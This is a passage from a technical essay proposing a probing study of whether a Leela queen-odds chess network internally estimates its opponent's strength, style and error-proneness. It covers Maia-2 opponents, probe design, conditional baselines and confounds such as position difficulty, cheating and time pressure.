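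This is possible because any prediction above 50 percent leads to the same choice in this game, so a player can choose well with badly wrong probabilities. The chess trap has the same property, since it is the better move for every $q$ below 0.75. An odds engine that chooses traps well may have learned only whether its opponents' $q$ is usually above or below 0.75. A probe for the value of $q$ could then fail even though the engine exploits its opponents.

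Xie and colleagues also tested inferring information about an opponent separately from using it. When they told GPT-5.4, a larger model from OpenAI, what the opponent expected it to do, it made the best choice in 96.3 percent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 percent. In a larger set of matches, where it had to infer the opponent's expectations from the match history, its reports were less accurate than a constant guess. The 54 decisions came from only six matches, and a simple rule could have turned the supplied information into good choices. Still, the contrast supports the earlier point that a network can respond to a supplied rating even if it cannot infer one from the moves.

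### Recognising an opponent and beating it

A different line of research trains networks to describe players. In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) created hundreds of artificial players by giving neural networks random weights. They then trained encoders, networks that turn records of a player's games into 128 numbers. The results show which properties of a player a linear model can recover from a good description of that player's behaviour, but not what a competing agent would learn, because the encoders don't play the games themselves.

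One test of strength was to predict a player's average winnings against an opponent that moves at random, and another was to predict the result between two particular players. The table shows how much a linear model reduced the mean squared error, compared with always predicting the average. Kuhn poker has three cards, and Leduc is the six-card game from the poker experiment described earlier.

| Description of the player | Kuhn, random opponent | Kuhn, particular opponent | Leduc, random opponent | Leduc, particular opponent |
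|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of action probabilities | 72% | 78% | 22% | Too large to run |
| Encoder trained to tell players apart | 71% | 47% | 28% | 9% |
| Encoder trained partly to imitate players | 72% | 52% | 32% | 19% |

In Kuhn poker, a full list of what a player does in every situation worked at least as well as the encoders. The encoders did better only in the larger game, where that list contains 2,808 numbers. As with the raw-history baseline, a learned description is evidence that learning added something only if it beats a plain record. The encoders were also worse at predicting the result against a particular opponent than at predicting general strength, and an exploiter needs to know about a particular pairing.

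Wang and colleagues also tested whether a linear model could predict exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent would win from a player. This time, they described each player by a list of numbers that, when given as input to a single shared network, makes it play as that player. Using these lists, the linear model reduced the error by 19 percent in Kuhn poker and 80 percent in Leduc. Because the lists determine how the player behaves, the result is closer to reading a supplied rating in Maia-2 than to finding an estimate that a network formed from its opponent's play. The players also came from a different population, so the percentages are hard to compare with those for strength. When the linear model received a player's raw network weights instead, it did far worse than always predicting the average.

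In the experiment most relevant to an odds engine, Wang and colleagues tested whether recognising an opponent helps to beat it. In liar's dice, a bluffing game, the encoder trained to tell players apart could pick the right player out of 500 about 90 percent of the time, given five example games from each. The researchers then used the encoder's descriptions to choose a counter-strategy from a library of 450 players for each of 50 new opponents. They estimated how well each library player would do against a new opponent from its known results against similar ones.

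Always choosing the library player with the best average record earned 0.343 per game, while choosing with the encoder's help earned 0.351. Choosing the best library player against each opponent would have earned 0.538, so the encoder captured only about 4 percent of the possible gain. In Leduc poker, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Training a better measure of similarity between players didn't help, so the researchers concluded that the descriptions lacked the information needed to exploit an opponent.

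An encoder can tell players apart by any consistent habit, including habits that don't weaken their play. A probe that recognises individual chess players or their style could do the same. A probe for habits that an odds engine could exploit needs a label closer to the opponent's mistakes, such as how often a player misses the only good reply in a certain kind of position.

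## How would one set up a probing study of an odds engine?

No one appears to have carried out the protocol proposed here. It would test whether an odds network's activations contain an estimate of the particular opponent's skill and habits, beyond what one could infer from simple features of the network's input. It needs a public odds network, human-imitating networks to play against it, and a strong reference engine, such as Stockfish, to judge the opponents' moves.

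### The network and its opponents

The obvious network to study is the queen-odds network that appeared on GitHub in November 2024. Kaufman confirms that the bot LeelaQueenOdds used it until late July 2025, so many people have played against exactly these weights. In April 2025, he said demand was up to 3,000 games a day, down from 6,000 or 7,000 a couple of weeks earlier. The network learned to give odds only as White, so it should play White in every game of the study.

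The odds engine would mainly play against Maia-2, set to each of its 11 rating bands in turn. CSSLab, the research group behind the Maia networks, has released rapid and blitz versions, and the blitz version suits a comparison with human blitz games. Maia-2's move probabilities depend only on the current position and the two ratings it receives, so a researcher can calculate how well its setting can be inferred from a few of its moves, which is impossible with a person.

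Three details of the set-up matter:

- The opponent's rating that Maia-2 receives should stay the same in every game, so that only the skill of the imitated player varies.
- Maia-2 should pick moves at random according to its probabilities. If it always played its most likely move, most of its blunders would disappear.
- The odds engine should use the same search settings against everyone, without its opening book. Kaufman writes a book for the bots, and it would make many games begin alike. The games could start instead from 50 short openings taken from human odds games.

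With Maia-2 as the opponent, the researcher knows the exact skill setting, whereas a person rated 1500 may be underrated or tired. But the setting may not match how well Maia-2 plays in odds games, because it learned from ordinary games, in which one side rarely starts without a queen. The researcher should first check that Maia-2 makes smaller mistakes at higher settings in odds games.

Each band would have three versions with different styles, making 33 opponents. At 600 games each, that is 19,800 games, close to the 20,000 Karvonen used to train and test his probes. Taking three positions from each game, at least five moves apart so that their histories don't overlap, would give about 59,000 positions.

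A second panel would use Maia-3, set to ratings from 1000 to 2600. Maia-3 differs in design from Maia-2 and also takes earlier positions into account, so a probe that had learned only Maia-2's peculiarities should do badly on this panel. The panel would stop at 2600 because Carlson found Maia-3's response to ratings unreliable above that level.

### Recording the activations

Once the games are finished, the researcher runs the network once on each sampled position, together with the seven real positions before it, and saves the activations at every layer. This step leaves out the engine's search, so anything the probe finds must come from the weights and the real game. Joshi's search-contempt would add its own assumption of a weak opponent, and most positions inside a search have histories that include moves nobody played.

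Positions where the engine is to move and positions where the opponent is to move need separate probes. The history contains the opponent's last four moves when the engine is to move, but only the last three when the opponent is. If the probe works only on the opponent's turn, the network may estimate skill to predict human moves but not to choose its own.

The network has too many activations for the probe to use them all. The Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* has 15 layers with 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 per layer. If the queen-odds network has a similar layout, the researcher could average over the squares and keep 768 numbers per layer. *Playing Dumb* did something similar with Maia-2, but averaged over feature maps, because Maia-2's attention layers don't treat squares as separate items. Averaging can hide information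 that is stored at only a few squares. In the look-ahead study, information about a move was usually stored at the squares involved in it, so a second version of the probe should add the activations from the square where the opponent's last move ended.

### Three labels

**Strength** is the rating band. For an opponent rated $r$, number Maia-2's bands from 0 to 10:

$$y_{\text{strength}} = \min\{10,\ \max\{0,\ \lfloor r/100 \rfloor - 10\}\}.$$

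A player rated 1540 is in band 5, and everyone rated 2000 or more is in band 10. The researcher can also use the rating itself for Maia-3 and for people.

**Style** is what remains of a player's preferences after accounting for rating. One example is willingness to exchange pieces, but a raw count of exchanges would partly measure skill, because exchanging is usually good play for someone a queen ahead. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post about a related bot's results, lists trading when ahead among the habits that helped them beat that bot.

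To avoid this, the label uses only positions where the reference engine finds both an exchange and some other move within 0.3 pawns of the best. Let $D$ be the set of such positions, from the player's other games, in which the player chose one of these near-best moves. Then

$$y_{\text{style}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D}\left(x_t - \hat{p}_t\right),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the player exchanged and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of exchanges that Maia-2 predicts among the near-best moves for someone of that rating. A player with a score of 0.15 exchanges 15 percentage points more often than others of the same rating.

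Maia-2 imitates the average player in each band, so its style score is close to zero at every setting. The researcher therefore has to add differences in style by multiplying the probability of each near-best exchange by $e^{\beta}$, then rescaling the probabilities of all near-best moves to keep their total the same. Setting $\beta$ to −1, 0 and 1 gives the three versions of each band. If exchanges originally made up 20 percent of the near-best probability, they would make up about 8, 20 and 40 percent in the three versions. The opponents' strength should hardly change, because probability shifts only between moves of nearly equal value.

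**Error-proneness** is the average loss on the opponent's later moves, which the network has not received when the researcher records its activations. Let $v^*(s)$ be the reference engine's value, in pawns, of the best move in position $s$, and $v(s,a)$ its value of move $a$. The loss is

$$\ell(s,a) = \min\{5,\ v^*(s) - v(s,a)\},$$

where the cap prevents a single disaster from dominating the average. If $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the next $m$ positions in which the opponent moves, and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the moves played, then

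$$y_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\ell(s_j,a_j) - \sum_a p_{1500}(a \mid s_j)\,\ell(s_j,a)\right].$$

The second term is Maia-2's expected loss in the same position when set to 1500. Subtracting it corrects for difficulty, so an opponent isn't labelled error-prone just for reaching difficult positions.

Pawns are a better unit for measuring mistakes here than the chance of winning. *Playing Dumb* counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, but a player who is a queen ahead can lose a knight and still be winning easily. That threshold would miss many of the mistakes that let the odds engine catch up.

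Ten later moves would be a reasonable choice for $m$. The label is still noisy, because a player who blunders on 15 percent of moves makes only one or two blunders in ten moves. For Maia-2, the researcher can remove most of this noise by replacing $\ell(s_j,a_j)$ with the average loss over all possible moves, weighted by the probability that Maia-2 plays each one.

### Fitting the probe

For labels on a scale, the probe is a ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the activations while penalising large weights:

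$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for position $i$ at one layer, rescaled so that each has the same spread, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To separate weak from strong opponents, with $y_i$ equal to −1 or 1, the probe is a logistic regression:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

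The probe's output, $w \cdot h + b$, estimates the logarithm of the odds that the opponent is strong. Bands 0 to 3 could count as weak and bands 7 to 10 as strong, leaving a gap between them as Karvonen did. *Playing Dumb* penalised the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. This sets many weights to zero and would also work here.

The researcher should divide the data by opponent, game and opening at once:

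| Part | Opponents | Openings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Maia-2, even-numbered bands | 30 of the 50 | Fit the weights |
| Validation | Maia-2, even-numbered bands | 10 others | Choose the layer and $\lambda$ |
| Test | Maia-2, odd-numbered bands | The last 10 | Report the result |
| Second test | Maia-3 | The last 10 | Check a different imitator |

All positions from one game stay in the same part of the data. Testing the probe on bands left out of training shows whether its output follows strength in general. A probe that had only learned to recognise the six training bands separately would be unlikely to place the other bands correctly between them.

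With a less careful split, repeated openings can put the same positions in both the training and test data. Carlson kept each player's later games for testing, yet 10.8 percent of the test decisions repeated a player, position and move from that player's earlier games. Removing the repeats made little difference to his results for predicting moves, but repeats could distort the results of a strength probe more, because players of different ratings favour different openings.

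The researcher should probe every layer and choose the best one using only the validation games, because choosing among 15 layers on the test games would inflate the result. The scores for the other layers are still worth reporting, since they show where in the network the information becomes available.

### What to report

A rating probe can score well just by reading the material on the board, so its raw score means little. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose fitting two probes, one on simple baseline features $B$ and the other on $B$ together with the activations $h$. With $R^2$ for the share of the label's variation that a probe accounts for on the test games, the score to report is

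$$\text{gain} = R^2(B,h) - R^2(B).$$

Giving the baseline to both probes helps the study detect new information in the activations. If the activations held only what the baseline lacks, a probe on the activations alone could score lower than the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in the language network RoBERTa. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but most of what faded was already available from the word itself, and the rest lasted into much deeper layers. A study that compares layers of an odds network could make the same mistake with information already available from the material on the board.

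What the gain means depends on $B$, so the researcher should report the gain over two versions of it. The first contains only features of the current board, such as the material on each side, the number of legal moves and the reference engine's evaluation. A gain over these features could come from the opponent's recent moves. The second version adds the losses on those moves, the difficulty of the positions, and whether the moves were exchanges. A gain over this version is stronger evidence, because it requires more than a record of recent mistakes.

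A small gain may mean that the network ignores evidence about its opponent or that there is little evidence to use. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with both a floor, which is what simple features predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom. The share of it that the activations recover is

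$$U = \frac{R^2(B,h) - R^2(B)}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2(B)}.$$

Garg tested this on small networks trained to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects vary between studies. When he changed the kind of data, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78 to 82 percent, so the lower $R^2$ did not show that the representation had become worse. The same could happen with an odds network when the researcher moves from sharp positions to quiet ones, or from Maia-2 to people.

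For most networks, the ceiling is hard to estimate. Here the researcher can come close to calculating it, because Maia-2's probabilities are available for every band. After the moves $a_1, \dots, a_4$ in positions $s_1, \dots, s_4$, the probability that the opponent is in band $k$ is

$$P(k \mid a_1,\dots,a_4) \propto P(k)\prod_{j=1}^{4} p_k(a_j \mid s_j).$$

$P(k)$ is the probability of band $k$ given the oldest board in the history, and a separate model has to estimate it. The average band under these probabilities is the best possible prediction of strength. For opponents with an altered style, $p_k$ has to include the alteration. If $P(k)$ is estimated poorly, the ceiling will be too low and $U$ too high.

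The researcher should calculate the headroom before training any probe of the activations. It may be tiny, because the network receives only four moves. If it is below 0.02, for example, the researcher could conclude little from the probe's success or failure, and would do better to look for an odds engine whose network receives a longer history.

### Identical boards, different histories

The strongest version of the study compares two positions with the same current board, reached through different recent moves by the opponent. Nothing on the board, including the material and the difficulty of the position, can therefore explain a difference in the probe's output.

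A program can build such pairs from the recorded games by swapping the opponent's last two moves. Suppose the opponent retreated a bishop, the engine replied, and the opponent then moved a rook. In the swapped history, the rook moves first, the engine gives the same reply, and then the bishop retreats. The final boards match, and only two of the seven earlier boards differ.

Some other parts of the input must match too. A Leela network receives the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, so neither of the swapped moves can be a capture or a pawn move. The study should also leave out positions that have occurred earlier in the game, because the input marks repetitions.

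Looking for pairs in which the opponent blunders in only one history rarely works. Both histories start and end with the same boards. If the engine's reply is the best one in both, the opponent's total loss over the two moves equals the value of the starting board minus the value of the final board, so it is the same in both histories. The opponent can therefore blunder in just one of them only if the engine fails to punish the blunder. The histories would then also differ in how well the engine had played, and Leela networks already treat recent moves by a strong engine as evidence about the position.

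The histories can still differ in how hard the opponent's moves were to find. In one order, both moves may be routine. In the other, the engine's reply may create a threat that only one move answers, and the opponent finds it. The total loss is the same, but the second history suggests a stronger player. Maia-2's probabilities measure how strongly:

$$\Lambda = \sum_j \ln \frac{p_{\text{strong}}(a_j \mid s_j)}{p_{\text{weak}}(a_j \mid s_j)}.$$

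The researcher would keep pairs whose values of $\Lambda$ differ by at least 0.5 and where the engine's reply is about equally good in both histories. In each pair, one history is real and the program constructed the other. The real history should suggest the stronger player in half of the pairs, because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting which history is artificial.

The next step is to check whether the difference in the logistic probe's output follows the difference in $\Lambda$. A probe that reads only the total of recent mistakes will fail, because that total is the same in both histories. The odds network's parent should get the same test, since a network can keep traces of recent moves without estimating anyone's skill.

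### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Maia-2 gives the bishop and rook moves these probabilities:

| History | Opponent's move | Weak band | Strong band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Bishop retreats | 20% | 20% |
| Routine | Rook moves, one of several good moves | 15% | 15% |
| Difficult | Rook moves, allowing a threat | 15% | 12% |
| Difficult | Bishop retreats, the only good reply | 30% | 75% |

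In the routine history, weak and strong players are equally likely to play each move, so $\Lambda$ is 0. In the difficult history, the ratios are 0.8 and 2.5, so their product is 2 and $\Lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. An observer who began with even odds should keep the probability of a strong player at 50 percent after the routine history and raise it to 67 percent after the difficult one. The opponent's earlier moves are the same in both histories, so they cancel out.

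Suppose the probe's output is −0.10 for the routine history and 0.25 for the difficult one. The difference of 0.35 has the right sign and is about half of the ideal 0.69. One pair can't show that the probe works, but suppose it gets the direction right in 1,240 of 2,000 pairs, or 62 percent. If the pairs come from different games, guessing would give 50 percent with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

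Suppose that in the main test, features of the board and recent mistakes give an $R^2$ of 0.10, adding the activations raises it to 0.13, and the ceiling is 0.16. The activations then add 0.03 out of a possible 0.06, recovering 50 percent of the headroom, even though a raw score of 0.13 would look negligible.

### Testing on people

The study should then test the probe on real games without refitting it. Kaufman reports that LeelaQueenOdds had played 698,000 games on Lichess by December 2025. The study would use blitz games that the bot played as White during the months when it ran the public network. The bot's search changed in late February 2025, which affects the positions it reached, so games from before and after the change need separate analysis.

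Some players would dominate the sample if the researcher took every game. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a spike in one graph for players rated 1400 to 1499 came from a single user with more than a thousand games. A limit of 20 games per person would prevent this. The post also suggests that people tend to stop, or take on harder odds, once they win consistently, so even a balanced sample won't represent players in general. If the researcher later refits the probe on human games, each person's games should all go into either the training set or the test set.

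The highest ratings need checking too. Carlson found that computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules supplied 76 to 98 percent of his unfiltered data above 3000. It would also be sensible to drop positions where the person has less than 30 seconds left, as Monroe and colleagues did when they trained Maia-3. Because positions from one person's games are not independent, the researcher can measure uncertainty by resampling the players 2,000 times, as Carlson did.

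If the probe works when the opponent is Maia-2 but fails when the opponent is a person, training a second probe on human games would help explain why. If the second probe works, the information about the opponent is present but in a different form. If it also fails, the first probe may have detected something peculiar to imitation players.

### What each claim predicts

The researcher should write down the predictions before looking at any test results. A gain would count as positive only if its 95 percent confidence interval lay above zero for both Maia-2 and Maia-3. In the last row of the following table, a trap is a move that does worse than the best move against perfect replies but better against the replies Maia-2 predicts for a weak player.

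| Measurement on the engine's turn | Built-in assumption only | Opponent estimate | Estimate used to choose moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over board features and recent mistakes | About zero | Positive | Positive |
| Probe's output in identical-board pairs | Unrelated to $\Lambda$ | Rises with $\Lambda$ | Rises with $\Lambda$ |
| Probability of a trap in identical-board pairs | Unrelated to $\Lambda$ | No prediction | Falls as $\Lambda$ rises |

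If the odds network relies on a built-in assumption about its opponent, it should also be more optimistic than its parent by about the same amount in both histories of a pair. If it adjusts to the opponent, the difference should be smaller after the history that suggests a stronger player.

The predictions for style and error-proneness are similar, except that a probe for error-proneness should partly succeed even if the network estimates only strength, because weaker players make more mistakes. To test whether the network represents more than strength, the researcher can add the opponent's true rating to the baseline features. If the probe still beats the baseline, that would suggest the network distinguishes between equally rated players who make mistakes at different rates.

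The trap prediction is the weakest of the three in the table. A different history may change the engine's move for reasons unrelated to the opponent, so a positive result would only justify the more direct experiment, which alters the engine's estimate of the opponent. A negative result is also ambiguous unless setting the trap is a close decision in some positions. The researcher should therefore leave out any trap that is the best move against both weak and strong players.

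## What else could a successful or failed probe be showing?

The main alternative explanation for a successful probe is that an odds network may have learned which positions people find hard and nothing about the person it is playing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* describes the bots in roughly this way, as exploiting the weaknesses of aggregated human play, with adaptation to a particular player as a future improvement. A probe for how error-prone the opponent is could still succeed on such a network, because almost anyone in a hard position is likely to make mistakes over the next few moves.

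### Hard positions and weak players

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan measured how much of human error comes from the position. They used 24.6 million moves from an online chess server and 880,000 from tournament games between top players, all from endgames with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these endgames, so we know for certain which moves are mistakes. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

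They then trained a program to predict blunders in the online games, using a set of moves of which half were blunders:

| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left on the player's clock | 53% |
| All of these | 75% |

Once the program had a measure of how difficult the position was, ratings and time added nothing. Ratings mattered more when the position was exactly the same. In 25 common positions, the player's rating alone gave an average accuracy of 62 percent.

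A simple model that the researchers fitted to the data shows how difficulty and skill combine. Let $\beta$ be the share of legal moves that are blunders, and suppose a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The logarithm of the odds of a blunder is then

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} - \ln c.$$

The first term depends only on the position and the second only on the player. The best-fitting $c$ was about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players, a difference of 1.9 in the second term. The first term rises by 4.4 when the share of legal moves that are blunders goes from 10% to 90%. A probe that reads only the first term will therefore predict mistakes well. These figures come from simple endgames, and the balance between the terms could differ in the crowded positions that odds engines aim for.

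The proposed label for error-proneness subtracts the loss that Maia-2 expects from a 1500-rated player in the same position, which should remove most of the effect of the position's difficulty. But where Maia-2 underestimates how hard a position is, some of that difficulty stays in the label. An odds network that knows better what humans find difficult could predict this leftover difficulty without estimating anything about the player. To measure the problem, a researcher can take positions that many people have reached, average the players' losses in each, and add this average to the baseline. Identical-board pairs avoid the problem.

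Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions in which stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones. In each of their examples the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so deliberate gambling doesn't explain the pattern. This is another reason to probe for strength and error-proneness separately.

### Positions that are equal only for engines

A strong engine's evaluation of a position misses part of what makes it hard for people. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions where Stockfish's evaluation is within a tenth of a pawn of equal. Park defined each position's skew as the difference between White's average score in Lichess games and the score predicted from the players' ratings.

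The skews are small, typically about two percentage points, but stable. Park split the accounts at random into two groups and compared positions within the same opening family. A difference of one point in the first group predicted a difference of 0.69 points in the second, or about one point after correcting for noise. The pattern recurred eight months later among accounts absent from the original games. In 71 positions, both groups had a skew of at least five points in the same direction, worth about 50 rating points.

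Players of different strengths largely share these difficulties. The skews measured among players rated below 1500 had a rank correlation of 0.40 with those measured among players rated above 1800, and noise in both measurements lowers that figure. In positions with large skews, the side with the worse results also thought longer about its move, spending 4.2 seconds compared with 2.5 for the favoured side, after adjustment for the time control and stage of the game.

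An odds network could benefit from learning such skews, which would hold for opponents of almost any strength. The proposed baseline of board features would leave them out, since the engine's evaluation explained only 2.1 percent of the variation in skew within opening families. A probe could then beat the baseline by detecting how well people in general do in a position. The baseline should therefore include a measure of difficulty based on human play, such as Maia-2's expected loss at a fixed rating or the average time people spend on the move.

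Park can't rule out that a skew partly reflects who plays the position, because people who choose a line may tend to know it well. A network could learn this effect as a fact about the position. Odds games also start far from equality, where nobody has measured skews this way.

### Skill left in the position

Besides losing material, a weak opponent may end up with a worse pawn structure. The design's first baseline covers material but not pawn structure, so it should add counts of doubled, isolated and passed pawns.

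Game length is harder to deal with. A Leela network's input doesn't include the move number, but the network can still learn to estimate the game's stage well. *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess* (Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave) describes a third output in Leela networks, alongside the policy and value heads, that predicts how many moves remain. If the engine usually beats weaker opponents sooner, the activations that feed this output will help predict the opponent's rating. Long games are also a selected sample, since they include only opponents who neither lost nor won quickly. Sampling every game at the same few move numbers would reduce both effects, though games that had already ended would still be missing.

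Another remedy is to add the parent network's evaluation and predicted game length to the baseline. The fine-tuned network's own outputs are less safe to use. If that network does estimate its opponent's strength, the estimate should affect those outputs, and including them would remove part of the signal the probe is meant to detect. The parent never learned to expect a weak opponent, so its outputs can account for the position with much less risk of hiding an estimate acquired in fine-tuning.

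A study that mixed handicaps would introduce a stronger clue to the opponent's rating. The bot LeelaPieceOdds offers handicaps from a knight up to a queen and two rooks. By Lc0's piece values, these differ by about 15 points of material, each worth roughly 70 Elo points, so the handicaps span more than 1,000 Elo points. People tend to choose a handicap that gives them an interesting game, so the missing pieces alone could reveal a good deal about their ratings. Using only queen-odds games removes this clue.

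### Narrow and wide rating ranges

The spread of ratings in a sample affects how good a probe looks. Suppose the network's input allows an estimate of each player's rating, with errors that have a standard deviation of 400 points. The following table shows the best possible results from this evidence alone in two groups of players, if both ratings and errors are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of ratings | Average error of guessing the mean | Average error using the evidence | $R^2$ |
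|---|---|---|---|
| 150 points | 120 points | 112 points | 0.12 |
| 400 points | 319 points | 226 points | 0.50 |

In the narrow group, the evidence barely improves on guessing, even though an average error of 112 points is much smaller than one of 226. Any error in rating points, including Karvonen's 150-point error, should therefore appear next to the error of always guessing the mean.

$R^2$ has the reverse problem, since it rises with the spread of ratings even when the evidence is the same. Leaving out the middle of the range, as the proposed weak-against-strong probe does, also makes the task easier. Scores from studies with different rating ranges are comparable only if they are recalculated for the same mix of players.

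### Labels that are wrong

Some accounts with very high ratings don't belong to unaided people. Carlson looked up the status of every account in his data and found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules supplied a growing share of the moves as ratings rose:

| Rating | Share of unfiltered data from engine or flagged accounts |
|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 12–42% |
| 2900–3000 | 59–77% |
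| Above 3000 | 76–98% |

Carlson's sample of players rated 1000 to 2500 contained no engine accounts. A probe trained on the unfiltered data could succeed at the top of the scale by separating computer moves from human ones, a distinction that a Leela network may represent for reasons unrelated to skill. Carlson excluded 2,892 accounts, which removed 21.5 percent of the data. Lichess can flag only the cheating it has detected, so it is also worth checking that the probe still works below 2500.

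Cheating causes more trouble if a researcher uses the results of odds games to label players' strength. Kaufman says the knight-odds bot almost never loses except to cheaters or because of an internet outage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use an engine in 1 percent of games and win 90 percent of those, while honest players win 0.5 percent of theirs. Nearly two-thirds of the bot's losses would then be to cheaters.

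The Jerusalem event avoided this problem, because Leela Chess Zero's organisers had the players in one room and offered prize money. But it was a small event, and its young players were probably underrated. Even a correct rating measures only skill at ordinary chess, so some people may be much better or worse at odds games than their rating suggests.

The label for error-proneness can also count a sensible decision as a mistake. One regular opponent of the queen-odds bot, who posts as M ANSARI, recommends giving up the queen for less than it is worth if that leaves a simple winning position. A reference engine counts this as a loss of several pawns. As a check, a researcher could recalculate the label without moves that begin an exchange. Lichess's own accuracy scores are no substitute at these odds. Kaufman believes they leave out positions where one side is ahead by more than ten pawns,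 which would exclude much of a queen-odds game that is going well for the person.

### Who plays the bots, and how often

People choose when to start and stop playing a bot, which changes the mix of opponents in the recorded games. Suppose half of all players win 30 percent of their games against it, the other half win 10 percent, and everyone stops after their first win. The stronger players play 3.3 games on average and the weaker ones 10, so three-quarters of the games come from the weaker half. People therefore win only 15 percent of the recorded games, even though the average win rate across players is 20 percent.

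This exaggerates real behaviour, though one commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* did roughly the same, playing about 70 games at queen odds until his score passed 50 percent. He also improved as he played, so a probe may link skill to openings or manoeuvres that people learn only by playing this bot many times. At the other extreme, M ANSARI reported in Kaufman's December 2025 thread playing about 1,400 games and winning around 20 percent.

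A limit of 20 games per person keeps frequent players from dominating the sample but doesn't remove the effects of practice or of stopping after a win. Using only each person's first game against the bot avoids both effects. If that leaves too little data, the baseline should include the number of earlier games the person has played against the bot.

People also play differently against bots than against humans. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they may copy the bot's fast pace and so play worse, and one commenter resigned more readily because the games are unrated. A probe could then underestimate players' ratings while correctly measuring how well they played that day. Comparing each person's thinking times against the bot with those in their ordinary games would show how often this happens.

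### The clock

Thinking time affects how well a person plays as much as a large difference in rating does. In Leela Chess Zero's account of the Jerusalem event, Kaufman estimates that strong players at rook odds perform about 600 Elo points better in classical games than in blitz, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for ordinary chess. The 600 figure is rough because it compares different groups of players. At queen odds, Kaufman put the official rating needed to break even at about 2350 in blitz and about 2550 with one minute per player plus one second per move.

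Simple corrections for time are unreliable. Lc0's instructions for contempt suggest adding 50 points for every doubling of thinking time. In a 60-move game, each player gets 120 minutes under the Jerusalem time limit and 5 minutes in blitz at three minutes plus two seconds per move. That is 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings, so the rule gives about 230 points, less than half of Kaufman's estimate. A study should use games at a single time control and the players' ratings for that time control, since Lichess rates each one separately.

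The time a player has left also matters, though perhaps only near the end. In the three-minute endgames that Anderson and colleagues studied, the blunder rate changed little until the player had about ten seconds left, then rose sharply. The proposed cut-off of 30 seconds would exclude that phase. The study also found that players blunder more often on moves they spend longer on, even in the same position, so a long think is better evidence of a player in difficulty than of a good move to come.

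Some players think the bot exploits their time pressure. In April 2025, M ANSARI wrote in a thread where Kaufman answers questions that the bot has "learned" that people fall for simple tricks once they hear the low-time warning. In December, he wrote that it has an uncanny ability to play moves that need accurate calculation when he has only seconds left.

The network can't be responding to how much time the person has left, because its input doesn't include the game clock. In the source code of lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela networks, the input named "halfmove_clock" counts half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, not time. If two games reach the same board by the same recent moves with the same counter, the network computes identical activations, whether the person has ten seconds or ten minutes left.

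The developers also don't describe a search that responds to the person's clock. The bot sets traps throughout the game, and people fall for more of them when they are short of time. To the person playing, this would look just like a bot that waits until they are short of time to set its traps.

The network might still have learned that people make more mistakes late in the game, when they are often short of time, if the games used to build its training opponent showed this. It would then apply that assumption to late positions even when the person had plenty of time. A probe could even predict the person's remaining time better than chance from the stage of the game and the quality of recent moves. Someone who didn't know what the input contains might take this as proof that the network tracks the time on the clock.

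### Why a probe can fail

A probe can also miss an opponent estimate that exists, and mistakes in preparing the data are the easiest cause to overlook. lczerolens rebuilds the board history by stepping back through a game's moves. If a researcher loads a position without the moves that led to it, the earlier boards stay blank. The library also has an option that fills all eight history slots with the current board. In both cases, the input loses the opponent's recent moves, which carry most of the evidence about who is playing. Researchers can avoid this by replaying every game from the start and checking that the earlier boards are present and different.

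**A failed probe may have read the wrong turn or layer.** The input always puts the pieces of the side to move first, followed by the other side's. The person's pieces are therefore in the second group of planes on the engine's turn and in the first group on the person's turn. Later layers may represent the opponent differently in the two cases, so the two representations could partly cancel out in a single probe fitted to both turns. The proposed design avoids this by using a separate probe for each turn.

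A linear probe can fail because the network encodes the opponent's skill non-linearly. Suppose the network represents a weak opponent by adding a vector to its activations when the engine is behind and subtracting the same vector when it is ahead. A linear probe fitted to equal numbers of both kinds of position would find nothing, although a separate probe for each kind would succeed. Splitting the data by material or evaluation can reveal such a code. Using a small neural network as the probe can too, but that network might compute the opponent's rating from recent moves, so it needs to outperform an equally flexible model that receives only the baseline features.

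A probe could fail because the network's training opponents varied too little. This is a serious concern for the public queen-odds network. *LeelaQueenOdds*, by the network's developer, notune, names Maia 1900 as the human-like network that produced the training games and mentions Maia 2200 only for testing. If the training games included no other imitation human, we should expect the probe to fail, and that failure would be weak evidence about networks trained against varied opponents.

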